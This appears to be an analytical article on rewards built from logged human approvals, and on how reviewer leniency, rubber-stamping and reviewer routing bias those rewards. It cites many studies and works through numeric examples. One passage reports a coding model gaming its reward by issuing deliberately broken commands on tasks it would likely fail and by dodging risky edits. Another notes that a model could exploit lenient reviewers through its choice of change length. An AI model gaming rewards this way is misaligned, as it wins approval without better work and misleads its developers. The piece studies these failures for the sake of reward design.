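# Reviewer leniency and habitual approval in rewards built from human approvals

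## How a human approval becomes a training reward

Developers can train AI systems on records of whether people accepted the systems' earlier work. For example, a programmer merges code that an AI system wrote, a support ticket closes after an automated answer, or a user clicks "yes" when an AI agent asks to run a command. A database records each event, and a training program can treat it as positive feedback. Below, a *logged approval* means a stored event that a system counts as a human accepting an AI output, and an *approval reward* means a training signal that a developer computes from such events. These events take little effort to collect and come from people doing real work, but they depend on the reviewer as well as the output. Some people approve nearly everything, some stop reading closely after dozens of requests in a day, and some approvals are logged even though nobody looked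 at the output.

### Three kinds of approval log

Suppose a web shop charges tax twice at checkout, and a programmer asks an AI coding agent (a system that edits files and runs programs by itself) to fix the bug. The agent changes two files and opens a pull request, a proposal that shows colleagues which lines of the shared code would change. On GitHub, where many teams keep their code, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. Administrators can also require an approval before anyone merges the proposal into the shared code. A colleague skims the two files, presses "Approve" and merges the proposal.

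A code review leaves a short record. The example in GitHub's developer documentation contains the state "APPROVED", a time, an identifier for the version of the code under review, and the reviewer's standing in the project. It has no field for how long the reviewer looked at the code or which files they opened.

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned merges into numerical labels. They took 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and cut them into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent signals that it has finished. They linked segments to pull requests where they could, and labelled each linked segment 1 if someone had merged the pull request and 0 if not. Only 9,750 segments, about 6%, got a label. The tax fix would get a 1, and so would every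 other segment behind the same pull request, including any whose code a later segment overwrote. Wang and colleagues also note that users sometimes undo the agent's changes or add their own repairs before merging, so a 1 can reward the agent for a person's work.

A support ticket becomes a reward in fewer steps. A customer writes that a parcel has not arrived, an AI system replies with a tracking link, and the ticket's status later changes to "closed". If the developer's rule counts a closed ticket as a success, the reply gets a reward of 1. The link may have helped, but a support worker may instead have closed the ticket to clear a queue, or a timer may have closed it after a week without an answer, in which case the rule has counted the customer's silence as acceptance.

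With a permission prompt, the approval comes before the action. An agent about to run a command, such as one that deletes a folder, stops and asks the user to allow or refuse it. The AI company Anthropic documents the log entry that its coding agent, Claude Code, then creates. Anthropic offers these entries to organisations for monitoring usage, not as training data, but they show what a developer would have to work with. Each entry has a decision, "accept" or "reject", and a source. A one-time yes gets the source "user_temporary". The answer "Yes, and don't ask again" gets "user_permanent". In the interactive command-line version, every later command that matches the saved rule is logged as an "accept" with the source "config" without a prompt, so one keypress can produce hundreds of accepts.

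A developer who dropped the source field would count all of them as human approvals. Keeping the field helps only partly, because in non-interactive sessions the later matches are also marked "user_permanent". Rejections are no more reliable. A user who dismisses the prompt without answering produces a "reject", and before a software update the log recorded some technical failures of the prompt as the user's "No".

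### From the log to the model

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and score. The model produces an output, some procedure gives that output a number (the reward), and a training algorithm changes the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. A common family of algorithms, policy gradients, follows this formula:

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model produces output *a* in situation *s*, R is the reward, and J is the average reward that training tries to raise. The larger the reward, the harder the update pushes the model towards that output. For a given R, the update is the same whether the reviewer read the output carefully or approved it by reflex.

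Developers seldom have a human verdict on every output, so many first train a reward model to predict human judgments, then use its predictions as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version, in which people compare two answers to the same question and the reward model learns a hidden quality score for each answer. The probability that a person prefers the first answer is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Even though the feedback comes from people whose job is to give it, Liu and colleagues call it "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous across annotators".

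Wang and colleagues trained such a model, which they call a critic, on their merge labels. They propose it as a reward model for reinforcement learning, but their own experiments use it to pick the best of several attempts, to stop early and to select training examples. They also tried another label, code survival, which is the fraction of a segment's lines that remain in the final merged change. They prefer this label, partly because they suspect that merges depend more on things outside the agent's control, such as whether a reviewer was available.

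Their evidence for that preference is mixed. They measured each critic by the chance that it scores a successful segment above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is guessing. When the critics also learned to predict 24 features of the agent's and user's behaviour, the survival critic scored 0.69 and the merge critic 0.58. Without those features, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. They also tested each critic on its own kind of label, so the comparison shows which label is easier to predict, and only indirectly which is closer to quality. A critic trained only on automated software tests scored 0.48 on merges. Reviewers may care about things that tests miss, or merges may depend heavily on the reviewers. The change from artificial tasks to real ones could also explain the low score.

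Acceptance carries some information about the output. Wang and colleagues further trained a coding model on 3,673 segments whose code had survived in full, and its score on a set of 500 software problems rose from 46.6% to 50.4%. Training it instead on the same number of randomly chosen segments gave a score of 46.2%. Some of the gain may come from choosing segments that produced usable code, since the random sample also drew on segments with no code.

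Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, skips the separate reward model for its autocomplete. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. That keypress is the event that earns reward. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

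0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by showing it only when *p* is above 25%. The production reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and collect the data for the next training step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Training was optimizing almost exactly that accept rate, so the increase doesn't show whether the accepted code was any better. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source set-up, which logs a rejection when the user makes other edits or lets ten seconds pass without pressing Tab. It therefore logs a rejection even when the programmer has only stepped away from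 the keyboard.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a comparable loop for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. Cursor serves the current version to users, converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it against test suites and releases it, as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues do not list the rewarded events, but they disclose that part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes. They also report an experiment on live users in which the measure of edits that persist in the codebase rose by 2.28% and the measure of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are measures of the finished model, not the reward used to train it. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, use messages directly, extracting reward signals from engineers' replies to a coding assistant.

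Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued a malformed command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward both times. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. It may not, because a user who accepts code out of habit produces the same reward as one who has read it.

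### A model of the reviewer's decision

A small model helps to say what goes into an approval. A reviewer approves when perceived quality plus personal leniency plus chance exceeds a threshold. For reviewer *j* and output *i*:

approve if aⱼqᵢ + λⱼ + εᵢⱼ > τ

Let qᵢ be +1 for a good output and −1 for a bad one. The number aⱼ measures how strongly the difference between good and bad reaches the reviewer, through attention and skill. The term λⱼ is leniency, a tendency to approve more often than others would on the same outputs; its opposite is severity, or strictness. Chance, εᵢⱼ, covers such things as an interruption or a lucky glance at the right line, and τ is a threshold common to all reviewers. If chance follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve that is convenient here, two rates describe each reviewer:

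- true-approval rate, the share of good outputs that the reviewer approves: Tⱼ = σ(λⱼ − τ + aⱼ)
- false-approval rate, the share of bad outputs that the reviewer approves: Fⱼ = σ(λⱼ − τ − aⱼ)

Discrimination is how well the decisions separate good from bad, and for yes/no decisions it is Tⱼ − Fⱼ. More leniency raises both rates, while more attention raises Tⱼ and lowers Fⱼ. When attention, aⱼ, is zero, the rates are equal and discrimination is zero, however lenient or strict the person is. Rubber-stamping, which is approving with little or no inspection, puts aⱼ at or near zero. Extreme leniency also brings discrimination close to zero, because both rates approach 100%.

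The log shows none of these quantities. It shows an approval rate, which also depends on the share *g* of good outputs among those the reviewer happened to receive: gT + (1 − g)F. Take three reviewers who each see 1,000 outputs and approve 900 (the figures are invented):

| | Careful reviewer, good work | Lenient reviewer | Rubber-stamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs received | 900 | 600 | 600 |
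| True-approval rate | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| False-approval rate | 9% | 78% | 90% |
| Discrimination | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Good outputs approved | 891 | 588 | 540 |
| Bad outputs approved | 9 | 312 | 360 |
| Bad outputs among the 100 rejected | 91 | 88 | 40 |

Each of the three reviewers adds 900 ones and 100 zeros to the training set. Yet an approval from the careful reviewer multiplies the odds that an output is good by T/F = 11, one from the lenient reviewer by about 1.26, and one from the rubber-stamper by 1, which leaves them unchanged. The lenient reviewer's rejections are more informative than the approvals, because 88 of the 100 rejected outputs are bad, compared with 400 of the 1,000 outputs received. A developer who discarded this reviewer's data as too generous would lose some of the better evidence in the log.

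Comparisons between two answers avoid part of this problem because, when one person judges both, the same λⱼ applies to each and cancels. This is consistent with the point by Liu and colleagues that such data identify only differences in reward. With a single yes or no, λⱼ does not cancel. In Cursor's simplified scheme, this means the same suggestion can earn a negative average reward from one user and a positive one from another. A strict user who accepts it 20% of the time gives it an average of −0.05 per showing, while a lenient user who accepts it 40% of the time gives it 0.15.

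This matters most when different outputs tend to go to different reviewers. A confounder is a factor that affects both which output is judged and the judgment itself, so it distorts comparisons between outputs. Suppose a company gives a new version of its coding agent to volunteers first. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, who merge code more readily. Enthusiasm is then a confounder because it affects both which version a person reviews and how leniently they judge it, and the new version's higher merge rate is partly due to the volunteers' goodwill.

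A developer who has only the log sees 900 approvals in 1,000 from each of the three reviewers. The following sections examine how much a logged approval depends on the output, and how much it depends on the reviewer and the circumstances in which the request arrived.

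## When leniency only adds noise and when it biases the reward

A developer who compares two models by their logged approvals is comparing two averages. Each average runs over the people who reviewed that model's outputs, and those who reviewed the most count the most. For model *m*,

Pₘ = Σⱼ wₘⱼ [ gₘⱼTⱼ + (1 − gₘⱼ)Fⱼ ]

Here Pₘ is model *m*'s logged approval rate, wₘⱼ is the share of its outputs that reviewer *j* sees, and Σⱼ means the sum over all reviewers. The bracket is reviewer *j*'s approval rate for that model, where gₘⱼ is the share of good outputs among those *j* receives from *m*, and Tⱼ and Fⱼ are *j*'s true-approval and false-approval rates.

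The developer wants to measure *g*, the quality of the work. But if the shares *w* differ between two models, their approval rates can differ even when their work is equally good.

### How routing can reverse a ranking

Suppose a company has two reviewers. L is lenient and approves 95% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones. S is strict and approves 80% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. 60% of model A's outputs and 70% of model B's are good, regardless of who reviews them. L then approves 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81% of model A's outputs, and the other three approval rates are calculated the same way.

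| | Approval by L | Approval by S | Logged approval, uneven routing | Logged approval, equal routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (60% good) | 81% | 52% | 75.2% | 66.5% |
| Model B (70% good) | 84.5% | 59% | 64.1% | 71.75% |

With uneven routing, L reviews 80% of A's outputs and 20% of B's. A's logged approval is 0.8 × 81% + 0.2 × 52% = 75.2%, and B's is 0.2 × 84.5% + 0.8 × 59% = 64.1%. A comes out 11.1 points ahead, although both reviewers approve B's outputs more often. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

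The 11.1 points are the result of two opposing effects. If both models' outputs were split evenly between the reviewers, B's better work would put it 5.25 points ahead. But S reviews 60 percentage points more of B's outputs than of A's, and approves on average 27.25 points less often than L. This lowers B's approval rate by 0.6 × 27.25 = 16.35 points relative to A's. If the two models' routing had been swapped, the same 16.35 points would have increased B's lead to 21.6 points, more than twice the true gap in quality. A smaller imbalance in routing can still put A ahead. If L reviews 60% of A's outputs and 40% of B's, A's approval rate is 69.4% and B's is 69.2%.

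Reversals like this occur in real approval logs. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Maintainers merged 79.8% of those the agents made alone, but only 53.8% of those that listed a co-author, usually a human. Most of the data came from Codex, which had a high merge rate and almost never listed a co-author. Within four of the five agents, co-authored pull requests had a higher merge rate than solo ones, by 41 percentage points for Copilot and 34 for Devin, but only slightly for the other two.

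Splitting the log by reviewer would fix the invented comparison, because each reviewer there gets a typical sample of each model's work. Real groups are seldom so comparable. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository, Devin's gap fell to 1.6 points. Copilot's remained at 36 points, but many of its solo pull requests were unfinished drafts with a single commit (one saved set of changes). Among pull requests with several commits, the gap was 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. Only 38 solo pull requests were left in that comparison, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from co-authors. These comparisons grouped pull requests by agent and repository, but splitting a log by reviewer presents the same difficulty. If reviewer S gets A's hardest tasks, S's approval rates for A and B are not a fair comparison of the two models.

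Sometimes people merge their own code without anyone else approving it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agent and human pull requests in the same repositories. Among those that nobody else had approved, 61% of the human pull requests were merged into the shared code, compared with 12% of the agent ones. Human authors did the merging themselves in 88% of their cases. Counting every merge as an approval would therefore include many approvals that human authors gave themselves.

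### When leniency is only noise

The same problem can arise when training a single model. Suppose A and B are now two styles in which the model can write code, such as long changes and short ones, and L reviews most of the long ones. With a reward of 1 for each approval, the long style averages a reward of 0.752 and the short style 0.641, so training makes the long style more common even though it is worse.

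It is different if the company settles who will review a task before the model writes anything, for example by a rule that L reviews all web pages and S all database code. For a given task, the reviewer's leniency then adds the same amount to the average reward of every output the model might produce. A constant *c* of this kind has no average effect on a policy-gradient update:

E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · c ] = c · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = c · ∇1 = 0

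The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so training cannot raise them all at once. Some individual updates will still go wrong because L often approves bad web pages, but over many tasks L's leniency does not favour one output over another.

Leniency adds only noise, not bias, when the choice of reviewer for a given task doesn't depend on the model's output. Even then, comparing approval rates across different tasks can mislead a developer. A model that mostly builds web pages will look better than one that mostly works on databases if the people reviewing web pages are more lenient.

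The argument also assumes that each reviewer treats all kinds of output alike. But a reviewer might read short changes carefully, approving 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad, and skim long changes, approving 95% of them whatever they contain. A bad long change would then earn an average reward of 0.95, more than the 0.90 for a good short one. A model that can choose the length of its changes will learn to write long ones, even with only one reviewer.

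### Why equal routing still shrinks the gap

If L and S each see half of both models' outputs, logged approval is 66.5% for A and 71.75% for B. The order is now right, but a true gap of 10 points has shrunk to 5.25. With the same routing for both models, and the same quality of work going to each reviewer, the formula for logged approval reduces to

P_B − P_A = (g_B − g_A) · Σⱼ wⱼ(Tⱼ − Fⱼ)

The sum is the reviewers' average discrimination. L's discrimination is 0.35 and S's is 0.70, so the average is 0.525, and 10 × 0.525 = 5.25.

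Leniency itself no longer appears in this formula. The gap shrinks because the reviewers cannot fully tell good work from bad, and strict reviewers can have that problem too. A strict reviewer who approves 40% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones would shrink the gap exactly as much as L does.

The same effect occurs when medical researchers sort patients into those who responded to a treatment and those who did not. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that sorting errors unrelated to the treatment generally pull the measured difference towards zero, while errors that depend on the treatment can bias it in either direction.

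Yang and Wang (2026) simulated both cases in *Benchmark Illusion*. They generated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the risk of a side effect by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale, then had three simulated readers label the records. The first reader got 15% of the labels wrong at random. It was the least accurate of the three, but its labels gave an estimated effect of 0.62, the closest to the true value. The second was right 93.6% of the time but missed 25% of the side effects among patients on the drug and only 1% among the rest, which lowered the estimate to 0.37. The third was about as accurate as the second but missed mostly side effects in the comparison group, which raised the estimate to 1.43.

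Uneven routing produces the harmful kind of error even when every reviewer is impartial. L and S each apply the same standards to both models. But if the developer ignores who reviewed what, the error rates depend on the model. Together, the reviewers approve 92% of A's good outputs and 50% of its bad ones, but only 83% and 20% of B's.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which the grader's error rates depended on the model being graded. A language model graded two other models' answers to exam questions with known solutions. In biology, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower in the raw grades (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3). The grader's discrimination was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. In mathematics, where the two models were nearly tied, Gemma still scored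 4.6 points lower. One grader marked every answer, so no routing was involved. The arithmetic would be the same for a human reviewer who finds one model's mistakes harder to spot.

In training, low discrimination mainly costs time. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a method in which a model answers each task several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If *p* is the share of bad answers, their model says that it changes at the rate

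dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is discrimination. When J is above zero, bad answers die out, but more slowly the smaller J is. When J is below zero, they take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy on new tasks rose or fell as the formula predicted.

This is partly reassuring about a reviewer like L, but real training stops after a limited number of steps, so slower learning usually means a worse model. Real mistakes are also less evenly spread than artificial ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines automated software tests that accept too many wrong programs but still separate right from wrong on average. As the theory predicts, training did not amplify the wrong answers. But in one run where overall performance held up, close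 to half of the reward given to wrong programs went to real bugs, which were concentrated on certain tasks. A reviewer who separates right from wrong well on average could likewise keep missing one kind of mistake without it showing in the average.

### Approvals that carry no information

A rubber-stamper's discrimination is zero, so the formula for the measured gap multiplies any difference in quality by zero. A person who approves 95% of everything approves 95% of A's outputs and 95% of B's. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing a model with an imperfect judge, excludes this case from the start because such a judge's verdicts carry no information about the truth. In the formula from Rad and colleagues, J = 0 leaves the share of bad answers unchanged, "regardless of the sample size".

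Someone with a little discrimination is different, because patience helps. Suppose a developer wants to collect enough reviews for the gap between A and B to be twice its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance produces. If one reviewer judges everything, the number of outputs needed from each model is about:

| Reviewer | Discrimination | Measured gap | Outputs needed per model |
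|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 10 points | 180 |
| S | 0.70 | 7 points | 400 |
| L | 0.35 | 3.5 points | 930 |
| Rubber-stamper | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

Rubber-stamping biases the comparison unless it falls equally on both models, because it favors whichever model the rubber-stamper reviews more. If a person who approves 95% of everything replaces L in the example and the routing stays uneven, A's logged approval becomes 86.4% and B's 66.2%. A, the worse model, then leads by 20 points instead of 11.

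### What a larger log can fix

In a small log, chance can put the worse model ahead. If the company sends each output to L or S at random and collects 100 reviews per model, B's expected lead is 5.25 points, but the standard error is about 6.5 points, so the worse model comes out ahead roughly one time in five. With 10,000 reviews per model, the standard error falls to 0.65 points, and B almost certainly comes out ahead.

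With the uneven routing, more data instead makes the wrong order more likely. At 100 reviews per model, A leads about 96% of the time, which leaves a small chance of getting the right order by luck. At 10,000 reviews, that chance has practically disappeared, because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the 11-point lead, which comes from the routing. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* draws the same distinction between random error, which a bigger study reduces, and systematic error, which would remain even in an infinitely large one.

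The number of reviewers also matters, because leniency averages out over reviewers, not over repeated approvals from the same people. Suppose half the reviewers in a large company are like L and half are like S, and each model's work goes to four people picked at random. This is fair, but one model can easily draw three lenient reviewers and the other only one. This chance variation gives the comparison a standard error of almost 10 points, however many outputs those eight people judge. With 400 reviewers per model, it falls to about 1 point.

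*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) covers the case in which users choose the model themselves. Raw averages then compare different groups of people, as with the enthusiasts who volunteered for a new coding agent. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under certain assumptions, a small experiment that assigns models at random is enough for a valid comparison if the models can also be rerun. The log is then useful only for reducing error.

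Jin and Syrgkanis also built a test from news summaries in which simulated users favoured certain models, and measured how much quality was lost by recommending the wrong model for an article. For a method that used only the log, ten times as much data reduced the loss from 0.0128 to 0.0123. For a method that used only randomized judgments, increasing their number from 20 to 200 reduced the loss from 0.0170 to 0.0121. The biased log therefore did better than 20 unbiased judgments and slightly worse than 200. The comparison is rough, because the loss with 20 judgments was 0.0140 in another set of runs, and Jin and Syrgkanis designed the bias themselves. Still, a developer with very little randomized data may reasonably prefer a large log with a modest bias.

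### Why a high approval rate does not prove leniency

A reviewer who approves 99% of requests isn't necessarily careless. If only 1% of the requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves exactly 99%. L would approve 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 60% = 94.65% of the same requests, and someone who always says yes would approve 100%. Judged by approval rates alone, the perfect reviewer looks more lenient than L and almost the same as the person who always says yes.

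A reviewer's approval rate becomes informative once the developer knows how much of the work is bad. If 10% of requests are bad and a reviewer approves 99% of all requests, then even if they approved every good request, they must also have approved at least 90% of the bad ones, so they are clearly lenient or inattentive.

A lenient reviewer's approval rate can understate the quality of the work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge's approval rate is too high when quality is below a certain level and too low when quality is above it. In the notation used here, that level is F/(F + 1 − T). For L it is 0.60/0.65, or about 92%, and for S it is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. L's approval rate is therefore too high for a model that is right 70% of the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the rate is 93.25%, which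 is slightly too low because L's wrongful rejections outnumber its wrongful approvals.

How often a reviewer is right is also not enough to show how well they tell good requests from bad ones. When 1% of requests are bad, a person who always says yes is right 99% of the time, while L is right only 94.45% of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges, human or automated, by discrimination or by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good outputs approved and the share of bad outputs rejected. On that measure L scores 67.5%, and the person who always says yes scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

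Both measures require knowing what the reviewer does with bad outputs, which are rare when the work is good. To estimate L's false-approval rate with a standard error of 10 points, a developer needs 24 bad requests. If 1% of requests are bad, the developer has to go through about 2,400 to find that many, and someone other than L has to identify the bad ones.

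## How outputs reach particular reviewers

Teams rarely assign reviewers at random. A rule may assign the code's owner, software may suggest a colleague, a risk score may send a change to a specialist, or a reviewer may take the item in the queue that looks easiest. Often the person who gave the agent its task approves the result. In each case, who reviews the output depends on some property of it. Leniency biases training when the model's output can influence who reviews it, so it matters whether that property is determined before the model starts work.

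### Code owners

A code-owners file lists who must approve changes to each part of the shared code, so the files a change touches determine its reviewer. An agent can often choose where to make a change, so the reviewer depends on the agent's choice as well as the task. For example, the agent could fix the web shop's double tax charge in the checkout page or in the tax library that the page uses. Suppose the lenient reviewer L from the two-reviewer example owns the page and the strict reviewer S owns the library. Suppose also that 60% of the agent's page fixes are good, compared with 90% of its library fixes. L approves 81% of the page fixes and S approves 73% of the library fixes, so rewarding approval trains the agent to avoid the library.

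Owners of sensitive code probably approve less readily. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners how likely they were to accept a colleague's change without further explanation once it had passed its automated tests. For low-risk cleanup, 86.2% answered "likely" or "very likely", compared with 8.4% for security-sensitive code. The same people answered both questions, so the gap comes from the kind of change, not from differences in temperament. Someone who owns only security code will therefore look strict in an approval log simply because of the changes they review.

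### Recommended and invited reviewers

At Meta, whoever writes a diff (the company's name for a pull request) chooses its reviewers, and software displays suggestions. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender trained on past reviews to predict who was likely to take part. The most useful predictor was the time a candidate had spent looking at the same author's earlier diffs, with 34% of the total importance. The number of reviews assigned to the candidate was next at 31%, while having worked on the files in question accounted for only 5%.

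This software therefore chooses reviewers more for their connection to the author than for their connection to the code. If an agent works through a person's account, a colleague's trust in that person may carry over to the agent's code and raise its approval rate. Familiarity could also lower the rate, because a colleague may know the author's usual mistakes. The recommender also uses the number of diffs a candidate has rejected, which accounts for 12% of the importance. Importance scores don't show direction, so it's unclear whether rejecting more diffs moves a candidate up or down the list.

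Rigby and colleagues ran three randomized trials:

- **A new recommender, on 82,000 diffs.** At least one of the top three suggestions took part in the review 73% of the time, up from 59%, and authors clicked on suggestions 27% more often.
- **A version that ranked busy people lower, with 28,000 authors.** A simulation on past data had predicted that the workload of the top-ranked person would fall by 73%. It fell by 18%, because authors skipped unsuitable suggestions and chose someone more experienced further down.
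- **Random choice among the top three, with 12,500 authors.** This applied when the author had named only a team. Diffs spent 11.6% less time in review.

The time reviewers spent on each diff did not change significantly in any of the trials. Meta monitors this time partly to catch rubber-stamping. The trials show that software can change who reviews what, and that authors override it using information that isn't available to it. The trials measured accuracy, clicks, workload and time, but not approval rates, so whether the new pairings were more lenient is unknown. Comparing approval rates between the randomized groups could have answered that.

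Many invited reviewers never respond. In *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018), Ruangwan, Thongtanunam and colleagues studied 230,090 proposed changes in four large open-source projects. Depending on the project, 16% to 66% of the changes had at least one invited reviewer who left neither a score nor a comment.

In three of the four projects, the best predictor of whether a person responded to an invitation was the share of earlier invitations they had answered. In the Android project, the odds of responding were more than eleven times as high for someone who had answered 89% of them as for someone who had answered 41%. People who had written code in the affected modules also responded more often, but the size of the change made practically no difference.

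Reviewers with a backlog of unanswered invitations were less likely to respond to a new one. In LibreOffice, the odds of a response were 57% lower for reviewers with two unanswered invitations than for those with none. But in three projects, people with more reviews already under way were more likely to take on another, probably because the most active reviewers tend to have more under way. Familiarity with the author mattered a lot at Meta but hardly predicted a response in most of these projects, perhaps because it had already influenced whom the author invited. Of 25 authors who answered a survey by Ruangwan and colleagues, 15 said they choose people who have often reviewed their work.

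As a result, an active minority supplies many of the verdicts, and its leniency strongly affects the log. This could make the logged verdicts stricter or more favourable. In the same survey, 19 of 25 reviewers said they ignore invitations when they don't know the module, so those who respond may be better at finding faults. But if people who dislike a change tend to stay silent, the remaining verdicts will be too favourable. The study doesn't show which effect is stronger, because it recorded whether people responded but not whether they approved.

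### Choosing from a queue

Reviewers who can choose which outputs to review go by how easy each one looks. Among the practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 64.9% said they put off or skip AI-written pull requests with vague descriptions. About half said the same of very large ones that the author hadn't split up, and of ones that changed the software's behaviour without adding tests. Some (13.4%) said they review AI-written pull requests last. Respondents ticked these answers on a list, so their actual behaviour may differ.

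A model controls almost all of these properties. Willing reviewers pick up short changes with clear descriptions early, while awkward changes wait, so the approval rate among reviewed outputs rises. If the developer leaves unreviewed outputs out of the data, the log contains mostly outputs that reviewers found attractive. If the developer counts them as failures, the model loses reward for work that nobody has judged, and it can get more reward by describing the same code better. That extra reward isn't evidence that the code works, though some of it is deserved because a clear description saves the reviewer time.

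### Approval by the person who ran the agent

The shortest route involves no second person. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) measured how common this route is among 40,214 pull requests on GitHub. People submitted 6,618 of them and coding agents submitted 33,596, the same number of agentic pull requests as in the data of Yu and colleagues. The study described each pull request by 64 features in six families: the size of the change and its commits, the description, the submitter, the repository, linked issues, and the reviews and discussion. The researchers then fitted one logistic regression to the human pull requests and another to the agentic ones. Each regression expresses the odds of a merge (the chance of a merge divided by the chance of no merge) in terms of those features.

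The study measured the importance of each family of features by removing it and checking how much worse the regression explained the merges. Features of the submitter accounted for 69.00% of the explanatory power for human pull requests and 76.15% for agentic ones. Reviews and discussion came second, with 7.08% and 4.68%. One feature recorded whether the submitter also integrated the change. When the same person did both, the odds of a merge were about 219 times as high for human pull requests and 5,419 times as high for agentic ones. Among merged pull requests, submitters had merged 77.51% of the agentic ones themselves, compared with 57.63% of the human ones.

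The odds ratios probably exaggerate the effect of self-merging. Yoshioka and colleagues counted pull requests that were still open as unmerged. Nobody has merged an open pull request, so if it was recorded as "not the same person", part of the association between self-merging and being merged is true by definition. For OpenAI's Codex, which supplied about two-thirds of the agentic pull requests, the regression separated merged from unmerged ones almost perfectly, which suggests that some feature is nearly equivalent to the outcome.

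The study also doesn't show whether the self-merged code was good. Every regression uses the merge itself as the outcome, and the associations are not causal. A user who merges an agent's code may have run and tested it for an hour or may not have looked at it. Users may also throw away bad attempts before opening a pull request, which would raise the merge rate without any leniency. The 77.51% is a share of merged pull requests, not the rate at which people approve what their own agents produce.

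Whether such a merge counts as independent review depends on who counts as the author. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that if the agent is the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer, and independent review is more common for agentic pull requests than it was for human ones. If the agent is a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and independent review has declined sharply. Treating the agent as a tool is the more cautious choice for an approval reward, because the person who ran it chose the task, wrote the instructions and wants the task finished.

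When a very small team forbids self-approval, the account that opens a change almost determines which account approves it. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) reports on Bashi AI, a startup with three engineers where he is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main code needed an approval from an account other than the author's. Over the next two weeks, people and their agents merged 263 changes under this rule. The lead's account had opened 185 of them, and the required approval for all 185 came from the other two engineers' accounts. Those two accounts had opened the other 78, and for 71 of these the required approval came only from the lead's account.

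The kind of review also differed between accounts. An AI agent had submitted all 71 of those approvals through the lead's account, in most cases with a script that approved once the automated checks had passed. Manji kept no record of which approvals he had decided himself and which he had left to the agent. One of the engineers also used review agents, but reported checking their findings before approving. Anyone comparing the lead's agents with the engineers' agents would therefore also be comparing two ways of reviewing. The study covers only merged changes, so it gives no approval rates.

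### When difficult work goes to strict reviewers

Risk-based escalation lets low-risk outputs skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that predicts how likely a code change is to cause a failure in live software, applies fixed rules and has a language model read the code. Changes that pass every check can enter the shared code without human review, and the others go to people.

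The limit depends on where the diff comes from. For trusted sources of AI-written changes, the safest 50% by predicted risk can qualify. For other AI sources it is the safest 20%, and for human authors normally the safest 5%. A source becomes trusted through a 60-day record with no incidents, few reversals and few human rejections, so identical changes can take different routes if their sources have different histories. Changes from a source whose earlier reviewers were lenient may also escape review more easily.

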